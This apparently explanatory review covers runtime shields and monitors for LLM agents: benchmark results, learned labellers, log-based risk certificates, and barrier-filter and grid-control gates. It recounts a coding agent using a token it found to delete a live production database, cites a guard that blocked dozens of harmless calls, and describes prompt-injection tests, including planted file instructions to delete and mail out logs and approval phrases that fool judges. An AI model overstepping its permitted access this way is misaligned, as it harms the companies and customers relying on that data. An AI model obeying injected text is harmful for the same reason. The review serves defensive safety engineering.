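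The token shield requires access to the model's token probabilities, and developers have to adapt it to each model's format for tool calls. The prompt shield works with any model.

Neither shield guarantees that the agent will fulfil its duties. On the main benchmark, MENTOR stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls even if a duty was still open, so only the prohibitions remained in force for the whole run.

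### Results on MANTRA and AgentOrca

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks from the MANTRA benchmark and 90 from AgentOrca. They ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the manual in all five runs. On the MANTRA tasks, GPT-4.1 interpreted free text for the shield. The table shows the share of successful tasks for two small open models.

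| Domain | Llama 3.1, no shield | Llama 3.1, prompt shield | Llama 3.1, token shield | Gemma 4, no shield | Gemma 4, prompt shield | Gemma 4, token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA, operations | 6% | 21% | 38% | 51% | 77% | 57% |
| MANTRA, Sneaky Sasquatch (treating patients) | 21% | 9% | 42% | 23% | 79% | 65% |
| MANTRA, retail | 5% | 18% | 30% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| MANTRA, airline | 20% | 36% | 57% | 34% | 66% | 50% |
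| AgentOrca, bank | 0% | 76% | 43% | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that advice works best for stronger models, which can act on it. Llama 3.1's results on MANTRA support this, but on AgentOrca the same model did much better with advice than with the token shield. The prompt shield also seems to have made Llama 3.1 worse at treating patients, but the paper gives the model's unshielded result on that task as 21% in one table and 7% in another, so the decline may not be real.

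The prompt shield also helped small commercial models. Across the four MANTRA domains, GPT-5.4 mini improved by 14 to 27 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 3 to 14. On AgentOrca's bank tasks, the larger open model Qwen3.6 gained much less than the small open models, rising from 82% without a shield to 90% with one. The most capable current models may therefore gain less than the table suggests.

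Advice seems to account for much of the advantage over other guards. AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in one run, including harmless lookups, because it applied a confirmation rule to a task the rule did not cover.

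A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignores the arguments of tool calls when scoring. In its patient-intake tasks, 68% of the runs scored as successful for an unshielded Qwen3 model had registered patients with details that contradicted earlier lookups. None of the successful runs with the prompt shield had this fault, because one of the shield's rules compares the registration details with the earlier lookups.

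Anand and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, which is true of the prompt shield but not of the token shield. With Llama 3.1 on the operations tasks, a call took 0.59 seconds without a shield, 0.73 with the prompt shield and 2.26 with the token shield. On the retail tasks, the token shield also increased the number of calls the model proposed per task from about 10 to 23.

### When a learned labeller supplies the state

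A shield can select the right actions only if its information about the state is correct. In the Seaquest test, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the learner only the screen pixels but computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal data. The shield therefore had the exact depth and oxygen level without image recognition.

No such data exist for free text, so MENTOR relies on a second language model, the labeller. Before the first tool call, the labeller turns the user's request into a structured event that records, for example, the route, the class and whether the trip is urgent. When a tool returns free text, the labeller picks one label from a short list, such as "500 km or more", or no label. The evaluator then applies its fixed rules to these labels.

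This puts the labeller in the trusted computing base of every rule that uses its output. If the labeller marks a 300 km trip as long, the evaluator will permit a forbidden flight, and if it marks an ordinary trip as urgent, the evaluator may permit business class. The rule about checking the distance before booking does not depend on the labeller, because the evaluator can enforce it from the tool calls alone.

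Anand and colleagues measured how much the choice of labeller matters by changing only the labelling model. The table shows results for a Qwen3-based agent with the prompt shield. A task counts as a success if all three runs succeed.

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 42% |
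| Qwen3.6 | 2% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2% | 44% |

On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the agent did much worse with a poor labeller than with no shield. Without a shield, the same agent had succeeded on 33% of them, even under the stricter five-run measure. On the retail tasks, the labeller made little difference. These figures combine broken rules with unfinished tasks, so they don't show how many forbidden calls the wrong labels let through.

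The tests also included no attackers. An outsider who can write to a tool's output could try to make the labeller choose a false label. The short list of labels limits the damage, as restricted answers do in FIDES, but a single false label can still permit a forbidden call. The urgency label is better protected because the labeller reads the user's request before any tool result arrives.

The wording of a rule determines what happens when the labeller picks no label. In the paper's formula, a label for a distance under 500 km triggers the ban on flights. With no label, the evaluator permits the flight. A developer could instead forbid flights unless a label puts the distance at 500 km or more. A missing label would then block the flight, although the evaluator would still permit it on a false label.

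In robotics, Scarbro and colleagues have studied the same problem with cameras. Their perception model returns a set of possible states instead of a single guess, and the shield permits only actions that are safe in all of them. They use test data to choose the size of the sets so that the true state is included with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Larger sets make accidents less likely but can leave the agent with no permitted action. The 95% applies only if future cases resemble the test data, and they may not, because the shield changes which situations the agent encounters.

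Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, derive a guarantee for whole runs. They use labelled data to estimate how often the perception model confuses each state with another, and allow a margin for the limited sample. The shield permits an action only if the probability that it is safe, given the observations so far, is at least β. If a safe action keeps the system safe for one more step with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This holds as long as the true error rates lie within the estimated margins. With β at 95% and γ at 100%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%.

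This shield was tested on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre of a runway. At the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of runs failed and another 21.5% got stuck with no permitted action. A simpler shield that used average error rates without a margin failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%.

Anand and colleagues give no such bound for MENTOR's labeller, and a bound based on recorded text would not cover an attacker's new wording. Developers can avoid the labeller for some rules. For example, if the distance tool returns a number instead of a sentence, ordinary code can compare that number with 500.

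## A certificate for any model: computing risk bounds from logs

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, without any attacker being involved. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, but the volume was tied to the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and some rental firms could not find records for customers collecting cars. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration.

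Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that opened the whole account. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them at once, with no way to undo it. The backups seemed to have gone too, but Railway had further copies at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway's chief executive told ABC News the company restored the data 30 minutes after making contact with the founder of PocketOS. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

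Information-flow control might not have helped, because a trusted-action check would have allowed the deletion if all the text in the conversation came from the company's own files. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues that code would have stopped the agent by holding every data-changing call until the user confirmed it. This control would have to cover the command line, because the agent sent its request with a general web-request command instead of a dedicated deletion tool. It would also depend on the user reading the confirmation prompt, and people approve most prompts.

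In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery also depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. Their guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 recorded runs with an attributable attack, compared with 18 for a simple split into reading and writing. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. *POLAR* (2026) goes further by working out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action.

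For actions that nobody can reverse, the useful quantity is the chance that the agent ever takes one. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) computes an upper bound on that chance from an agent's logs. The controller, the part of a system that chooses its actions, is here the language model, which nobody can analyse directly and which its users replace every few months. A bound for one model would no longer apply once that model was replaced, so the paper's bound applies to the interface, where a shield lists the permitted actions.

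### From a transcript to a few yes-or-no facts

A transcript can grow without limit, so the shield uses a short list of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false. The paper's file-system test has four: the agent is in the protected directory, it can write there, it has confirmation, and it has issued a destructive call. Four predicates give at most 16 states.

The actions are types of tool call. In the test they are "read", "chmod" (which changes permissions), "write", "delete", "send" and "HALT". HALT hands control to a person and ends the task. The shield permits it in every state, so the agent always has a permitted action. If a tool is harmless with some arguments and dangerous with others, the engineer has to split it into several actions or add a predicate.

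A pair of a state and an action is called a row. Each row has a probability for every possible next state, and together the rows form a finite controlled Markov chain. The bound rests on four assumptions about this chain:

- The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Nothing else in the transcript matters, and the probabilities stay the same over time. This is the Markov assumption.
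- Harm is permanent. Once the agent has reached an unsafe state, no later action leads out of it.
- HALT always works and is safe in every state where harm has not yet occurred.
- The probabilities do not depend on which agent chose the action. A file system responds to "delete" in the same way whichever model sent the command.

The assumption that HALT is safe may not always hold. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and an engineer would then have to count the half-finished move as a state from which stopping is unsafe.

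### The riskiest agent the shield permits

Suppose for the moment that the probabilities are known. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest chance that any permitted behaviour leads to harm within k more calls, starting from state s. With no calls left, V₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For every other k, software computes

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

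Unsafe states keep the value 1, and the state after HALT keeps the value 0. The recursion is called reach-avoid because the agent should reach its goal and avoid the unsafe states.

Suppose a permitted "write" causes harm with probability 1% and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. With one call left, the worst-case risk is 1%. With two, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%, and with ten it is about 9.6%.

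A language model, by contrast, reads the whole transcript and may choose its actions at random. But if every action it executes is on the shield's list, its risk at each step is an average of the risks of permitted actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. Applying this argument one step at a time shows that no agent restricted to the list can have a risk above V, even if it is built on a model that has not been trained yet.

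Earlier shields also covered every agent behind them, so Baheri and Wei do not present coverage of any model as new. But it matters for maintaining a probabilistic guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues accept that developers must re-estimate the probabilities in their method for each new model. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain of the whole agent system from its runs. The chain's probabilities depend partly on how the model behaves, so a new model would probably need a new chain.

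### How wrong the logs could be

In practice the probabilities are unknown, and developers have to estimate them from logs, whose frequencies can mislead.

The engineer first lists every state to which each call could lead, without having to know the probabilities. Let k now be the number of states on that list for a given row, n the number of logged results for the row, R the number of rows with more than one possible outcome, and δ the accepted chance that the logs mislead. The method allows the true probabilities to differ from the logged frequencies by at most the confidence radius

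β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

This radius, β, limits the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's probability and its logged frequency. If the probability of harm is higher than its logged frequency, the probabilities of the other outcomes must be lower by the same total amount, so the sum counts the shift twice. The probability of harm can therefore exceed its logged frequency by at most β/2.

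For a call with two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, in a system with 50 rows and a δ of 5%, the logarithm is ln 2,000, or about 7.6. The table below gives the bounds when the log contains no harmful outcomes. The last column is for an agent that makes the same call ten times.

| Logged results for the row | Radius β | Bound on harm from one call | Bound on harm from ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
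| 1,000 | 0.123 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 1.9% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.2% | 2% |

Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Each row that could cause harm directly needs about 38,000 results for a bound of 1% per call, and 3.8 million for a bound of 0.1%. A company might collect that many results for file reads, but is unlikely to for deletions of a live database.

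Part of this burden comes from the formula, which handles any number of outcomes but is loose for rare events. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use Clopper-Pearson intervals, computed from the exact binomial distribution. With the same R and δ, 1,000 harmless results would give a bound of about 0.8% per call, and 10,000 would give about 0.08%. The researchers draw a chosen number of samples for each row from a simulator. The exact intervals should also be valid for logs if the Markov assumption holds and developers fix the sample sizes in advance.

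Fixing the sample size matters because an agent's earlier results influence what it does next. For instance, an agent may stop using a tool after it fails, so the number of logged uses depends on the results, but the ordinary formulas assume that this number does not. Baheri and Wei therefore choose the sample size n for every row before they look at any data, use exactly the first n results and discard the rest. If a row has fewer than n results, the method ignores them and assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list. For logs that someone has already examined, Baheri and Wei consider it safer to hold some back or to use bounds that are valid at every sample size.

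### The certificate and the search for a shield

The software then runs the recursion again with a second worst case. At each step it uses both the riskiest permitted action and the riskiest probabilities within the radius, which it finds by moving up to β/2 of probability mass from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones. The result, V̄, is the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, every permitted agent has a true risk of at most V̄ within T calls.

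δ applies to the collection of logs, and the risk budget ε applies to each task. If both are 5%, at least 95% of possible log collections would lead to a shield whose risk is at most 5% per task.

To build the shield, the software starts by permitting every action and computes V̄. While V̄ is over budget, it forbids one action in one state and computes V̄ again. At each step it searches for the removal that lowers risk the most relative to the usefulness lost. It measures usefulness by how often a reference agent, pursuing the task sensibly, takes that action in that state. An action the task never needs has almost no usefulness by this measure, so the software usually forbids it first. The software also gives priority to removals that leave some route to the goal.

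This greedy search always ends, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk. The search may forbid more than necessary, and in the worst case the agent is safe but can do nothing. The search can use the same logs as the certificate, because the confidence statement holds for all rows at once, whichever shield the software picks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their less restrictive design allows every safe behaviour in their model. In Heck and colleagues' example, a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a dangerous button. Under Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' design, the agent must divide its risk budget between the rooms before the toss, so it can reserve all of the risk for one room and none for the other. The shield then enforces that division. A language model would need extra software to state such a division at every step, whereas any model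 can work with a fixed list of permitted actions.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a problem where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to cross a 7-by-7 grid within 16 moves while avoiding a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the worst agent was almost certain to enter the block. They built a shield from 12,000 logged runs with a risk budget of 10%. Its certificate bounded the risk at 7.2%, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that always took the riskiest permitted move reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The rates for a competent agent and a random one rounded to zero.

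They then repeated the procedure with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, 2,500 runs and 12,000 runs. The true risk stayed within both the certificate and the budget every time. It averaged 0.2% with the smaller logs and 0.8% with the larger ones, while the certificates averaged about 7.5%. The method was therefore safe, but so cautious that the main shield forbade 50.5% of the available actions, counted separately for each state. The shield would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used all the logged data instead of discarding the surplus.

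The file-system test is closer to an office agent's work. The task is to make an authorised change to a production file after getting confirmation. The agent can cause harm by changing permissions in the production directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent and contained no example of either hazard. The table compares five filters built from these logs, with results averaged over 200 repetitions.

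| Filter | Certified risk | Harm rate with an adversary | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logging agent | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks with every filter. The filter that treated logged frequencies as the true probabilities gave unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it permitted them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same weakness in shields based on point estimates, which often missed their safety target with few samples. The shield in the last row treated unseen actions as maximally uncertain and blocked the four that could lead to harm.

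The certified zero must come from the engineers' lists of possible outcomes, which leave no permitted route to harm. It can hardly come from the counts, because even with 4,000 results for a row, one permitted call that could cause harm directly would add about 3% to the bound. The engineers also knew about both hazards, since they included a predicate to record a destructive call. The test shows that a disaster need not appear in the logs, provided that somebody has thought of it beforehand.

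### Seven agents behind one shield

The next test used the same, unchanged shield with language models. Three small models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, were each run at two temperatures. With the scripted agent, that made seven agents. Each ran 150 tasks, and in 39 of them the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the shield blocked a call, the software prompted the model for another, and it halted the task after four blocked calls in a row.

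Without the shield, the seven agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of their runs. With it, they caused no harm in a total of 1,050 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 2% for any one agent and 0.29% for the average across agents. Detailed results are available for five of the seven agents.

| Agent | Harm, no shield | Harm, shield | Tasks completed, no shield | Tasks completed, shield | Calls blocked per 100 executed |
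|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

None of these agents completed fewer tasks with the shield. The 3B model completed more. It tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the shield blocked that call, the model went back to get the confirmation. Those tasks would have failed if the software had halted at the first refusal. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 always started with the forbidden call, never found another way to do the task and always ended in a halt.

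For the 7B model at temperature 0, 31 of the 39 injections succeeded without the shield. The shield stopped all of them by blocking the injected "delete", but the model completed 83 of 150 tasks with or without it.

These models are far weaker than current ones. In this sandbox, the guarantee holds for stronger models too, because an agent can take only the six listed actions and the certificate already covers the worst agent. On a real computer, a more capable model could find actions that aren't on the list, as the agent at PocketOS did when it used a token it had come across.

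The number of tasks lost is also harder to predict than the risk. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that two systems can produce identical logs without a guard and still differ in how much intervention they need to stay safe. After a blocked call, one may stop safely while the other proposes a new violation. Ray also ran the same agent on 389 tasks with and without a guard that used a language model as judge. In 34 tasks, the attack succeeded only without the guard. In 5 others, it succeeded only with the guard, because blocking had changed what the agent did next. The bound from Baheri and Wei holds whatever the agent proposes after a refusal, but a developer has to run the agent behind the shield to learn how much work it will finish.

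### What a broken Markov assumption costs

Two transcripts can match on every predicate and still lead to different results. If the outcome probabilities for such transcripts differ by at most η, summed over all outcomes as for the radius, the bound rises by at most Tη/2, where T is the number of calls in the task. With ten calls and η at 0.02, that is an increase of at most 10 percentage points. The increase is zero if the lists of outcomes are right and leave no permitted route to harm.

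To check the assumption, Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. They found no significant dependence in any of 160 rows on the grid or 15 in the file system. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test flagged 4 of 7 rows, so it can catch a serious omission.

The test cannot show that η is small enough. The largest differences measured were 0.14 on the grid and 0.08 in the file system, both within the range that chance alone produced when the researchers shuffled the data. If these were the true differences, they would add more than 100 percentage points to the bound on the grid and about 40 in the file system. Looking further back does not help much, because it leaves too little data for each test. When the researchers also accounted for the previous action, no row on the grid had enough data to test. They conclude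 that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

### Missing predicates and unlisted outcomes

The PocketOS deletion shows how hard it is to choose the predicates. A shield would have needed predicates for whether the volume held live data and whether the token gave access beyond the staging environment. The request identified the volume only by number, so code would have had to look up what the number referred to. When the founder asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An engineer who made the same guess would have left out the predicate needed to check it. The action list would have needed equal care, since a single entry for "run a command" would have put this deletion in the same row as thousands of harmless commands.

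Some policies can't be reduced to a few yes-or-no facts. Ray's example is a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, which requires a running total for each. Ray's gates use counters to keep these totals. Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data. If a model makes that judgement, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, like MENTOR's labeller.

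Ray also measured how weak such judges can be, using 132 short instructions, 35 of them attack goals. The method had to set each judge's threshold so that the judge would miss at most 5% of violations. For all 23 judges, the only threshold that met this limit blocked everything. Adding a short phrase about an administrator's approval to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested this way.

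The lists of possible outcomes matter just as much, and more logs cannot make up for a missing entry. At PocketOS, the deletion also made the backups look unavailable. An engineer who had listed only "volume deleted" and "request failed" would have treated the backups as a safe way to recover. Adding an outcome to a list is always safe, but it loosens the bound. On the grid, listing every state as possible roughly doubled the radius. If the unsafe state is on every list, however, every call counts as potentially harmful, and a useful bound requires an enormous amount of data.

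Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of samples can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. They therefore assume either that the possible outcomes are known or that each has at least some minimum probability. With a known minimum, enough samples make it unlikely that an outcome has gone unnoticed. This second assumption may suit a simulator, but nobody can give a minimum probability for the rarest fault in a cloud provider's API.

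### Environments that change or respond

The certificate remains valid when the model changes, but not when the tools change. Abdelwahab reports that Railway altered its API after the incident so that deleted volumes are now recoverable for 48 hours. The same request with the same arguments now has a different result. This change made the agent safer, but an update that made it less safe would leave the old certificate based on the wrong probabilities. The company running the agent may not hear of such an update, because someone else owns the software. It would have to discard the old counts for a tool's rows whenever that outside tool changed version.

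The bound covers an injection that changes what the model proposes, because it allows for any permitted choice, but it does not cover an attacker who changes what a call returns. In the file-system test, each read obtained confirmation with probability 50%. If an outsider could write a file that counted as confirmation, they could set that probability to any value, and logs from months without an attack would not show the change. For any row an outsider can influence, an engineer can ignore the counts and assume the worst listed outcome, so that the shield depends on logs only for the parts of the environment that no attacker controls.

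## Limits on commands in physical systems

A shield built from logs has to estimate how its environment responds to each action, but for a water tank or a power line, engineers can calculate the response from physics and measure how close the system is to its limit. Control engineers use this knowledge to let an untrusted component issue commands to a physical system (the "plant"). That component can be an LLM agent whose tool calls open valves or change a generator's output.

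### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the plant. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a basic version of the monitor's rule. The monitor predicts the plant's state one step after the proposed command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the plant receives the safe controller's command.

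The safe set, like the winning region of a shield, must contain only states from which the safe controller can keep the plant out of danger. The monitor therefore doesn't have to judge whether a command is sensible, because a bad command does no damage if the safe controller can recover from its result. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as its example, a real system that takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

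How often the safe controller takes over needlessly depends on how much engineers can prove about it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that the untrusted controller gets only as much freedom as the certified region allows, and a conservative proof makes that region smaller than necessary. Their design for mobile robots enlarges the region by choosing among several safe controllers.

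Separating the proposer from the checker does not create a guarantee by itself. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to language models that recommend actions in industrial plants, with an independent evaluator deciding which recommendations are eligible. It disclaims Simplex's formal guarantees because it is a benchmark and has no verified controller that could take over.

### Slowing down before the limit

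Simplex replaces an unsafe command completely. A control barrier function allows a filter to change the command only as much as necessary. The function h measures the margin to the limit, so h is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for a system that moves in steps:

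h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Suppose a tank has a limit of 10 and a level of 8, so the margin h is 2. With γ = 0.25, the margin after the next step must be at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the level may not exceed 8.5. If a model proposes a rise of 1.2, the filter cuts it to 0.5. The largest permitted rise is then 0.375 from 8.5 and about 0.28 from 8.875. After ten steps at the maximum permitted rise, the level is about 9.89, and it never reaches 10. A smaller γ slows the approach. With γ = 1, the margin only has to stay at or above zero, so the rise of 1.2 would pass.

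If the margin is nonnegative now, (1 − γ) times the margin is also nonnegative, so the next state is safe, and so is every state after it. This proof does not depend on who proposed the command.

A valid barrier function requires that some available command meets its condition in every safe state. In the hot-water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues used to test shields, a valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. The water level alone would not be a valid barrier function, because the tank could be nearly full while the valve must still stay open. The function would also have to include the time until the valve can close.

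The filter also has to predict the next level correctly. Suppose an unnoticed leak adds 0.1 to the example tank at every step. If the filter always permits the largest rise the condition allows, the level gradually rises past the limit and settles at 10.4, where the condition requires a planned fall of 0.1 that the leak cancels. Because a bounded error causes a bounded violation, an engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.1 can compensate by setting the filter's limit at 9.6.

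The same condition can bring a plant back from an unsafe state. At a level of 12, h is −2, and the next margin must be at least −1.5, so the level must fall to 11.5 or lower. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves that a system that keeps meeting the condition converges to the safe set. Jäger and colleagues mention the practical drawback that filters of this kind can make commands switch rapidly back and forth.

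### Adjusting a controller or commanding the actuators

A language model responds too slowly to control a fast machine step by step. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend that the model change only the targets or settings of a certified controller, which then drives the actuators (the valves and motors that act on the plant). They compare this with systems in which the model commands the actuators directly.

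| | Model adjusts a certified controller | Model commands the actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Targets, constraints or controller settings | Movements or other control actions |
| Time between outputs | Seconds to minutes | Under a second |
| Remaining guarantee | The controller's stability | Weak, based mainly on tests |
| Example | LanguageMPC, which adjusts the settings of a driving controller | RT-2, which outputs a robot's movements |

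If the model fails to answer in the first arrangement, the controller keeps its last settings. If the model answers wrongly, Du and Chan treat the mistake as a disturbance. They assume that an error of δ in a setting changes the controller's command by at most L·δ, where L is a constant. Many controllers are input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. With such a controller, the plant stays within a bounded distance of its target as long as the model's error is bounded.

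Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system needs its own proof. They identify the lack of such proofs as the field's central open problem. The template also assumes that large errors are improbable. Under prompt injection, the attacker chooses the error, so a probability based on ordinary mistakes no longer applies. Ordinary code can restore a firm bound by accepting only settings within a fixed range, such as target levels between 2 and 8 for the tank. A hijacked model could still choose a useless level, but it could not make the tank overflow as long as the controller keeps the level close to whichever permitted target it is given.

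Rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a plant unstable, so even a range of individually safe settings needs further analysis. According to the survey, researchers have hardly studied this problem when a language model triggers the switches.

Direct command can be safer than the table suggests, because a barrier filter can keep the tank from overflowing whichever component sends the commands. But only the certified controller guarantees that the level will settle where the operator wants it.

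### Clearing overloads in a power grid

Most gates for agents assume that the system starts in a safe state. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) studies a power grid in which some branches (lines or transformers) are already overloaded and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. A gate that allows only actions that end every overload would block the first step of the recovery.

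SiLR handles each proposed tool call as follows:

1. It copies the current state of a grid simulator, applies the call to the copy and calculates the resulting power flows.
2. It checks that the tool and its parameters are valid, that no further branch has become overloaded, and that no existing overload has grown by more than 5% (apart from a tiny allowance for rounding).
3. If all three checks pass, it applies the call to the live system. Otherwise the model has to propose another, with up to three proposals per step.

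The checks treat each branch separately because the total overload can fall even when an action makes one branch dangerously worse. Suppose two branches are each overloaded by 10, and an action would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, but one branch would be much closer to failure. SiLR rejects the action because 19 is more than 5% above 10.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no other single score for the grid's state would solve this. In one possible state, branch A is overloaded by 2; in another, A and B are each overloaded by 0.9. Any score must rank one state at least as good as the other, so a gate that admits every step to an equal or better score would allow a move between them in at least one direction. Moving from the first state to the second overloads B, and moving from the second to the first more than doubles the overload on A.

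A barrier function for each branch would avoid the problem, but it would require every overload to shrink by the fraction γ at every step. SiLR's looser rule allows recoveries in which the agent has to relieve one overload before it can reduce another.

The main tests used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with eight steps per run. The table shows how many runs ended with no overloads.

| Rule for admitting an action | Three selected scenarios | All 24 scenarios |
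|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 of 21 | not reported |
| All overloads must end | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload may rise by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded branch | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| SiLR | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The paper's headline comparison of 21 with 9 comes from the three selected scenarios. Across all 24, the gate based on the total succeeded in 80% of runs, so its disadvantage there was much smaller. The difference in safety is larger than the difference in recoveries. When the researchers added voltage limits and listed 42,410 physically unsafe actions, the gates based on a single score admitted 41% to 54% of them, the rule against newly overloaded branches admitted 63%, and SiLR admitted none. In one run, a single-score gate let the agent increase the load on a branch from 212% to 282% of its capacity.

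SiLR guarantees that no branch becomes overloaded unless it was overloaded at the start, whatever the model proposes. The limit on existing overloads is weaker because it allows growth of 5% per step, which can compound to 48% over eight steps. SiLR also does not guarantee recovery. In a second test domain, battery control in buildings, the system recovered under the same checks in 15 of 15 runs with Llama 3.1 but only 10 of 15 with Gemma 3, whose permitted actions sometimes made no progress.

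In 60 attacked runs, the attacker could rewrite the system prompt and add text to everything the model read. No attack succeeded, but Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it left the grid worse off than doing nothing or produced a false report of recovery. Some attacks told the agent to make tiny, harmless adjustments that fixed nothing. Such an attack counts as a failure even if the overload remains, although an overloaded line on a real grid may eventually break down.

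The guarantee also depends on the simulator predicting the live system exactly. It did so in the tests because the live system was also a simulation. On a real grid, demand can change between the check and the action, and meters can be wrong. The check uses its own copy of the grid's state, so false readings in the model's text cannot affect it, but false readings in that copy would. The simulator and its data therefore belong in the trusted computing base.

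SiLR's checks also served as a reward for training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the nine hardest scenarios. Training raised its recovery rate without the gate from 77.8% to 84.4%. With the gate, the trained model reached 95.6%, so it had learned part of what the checks enforce but still needed them.

### When the monitor and the fallback are learned

A filter can also be trained. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that guardrails for language agents should work like the safety filters used in control engineering. Most existing guardrails only block outputs, but refusing to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes a crash. Their system, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

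People write only one part of ReGuard's safety judgement by hand, the margin function. In a driving simulation, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in a simulated shop, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe:

V = max over behaviours of (min over time of the margin)

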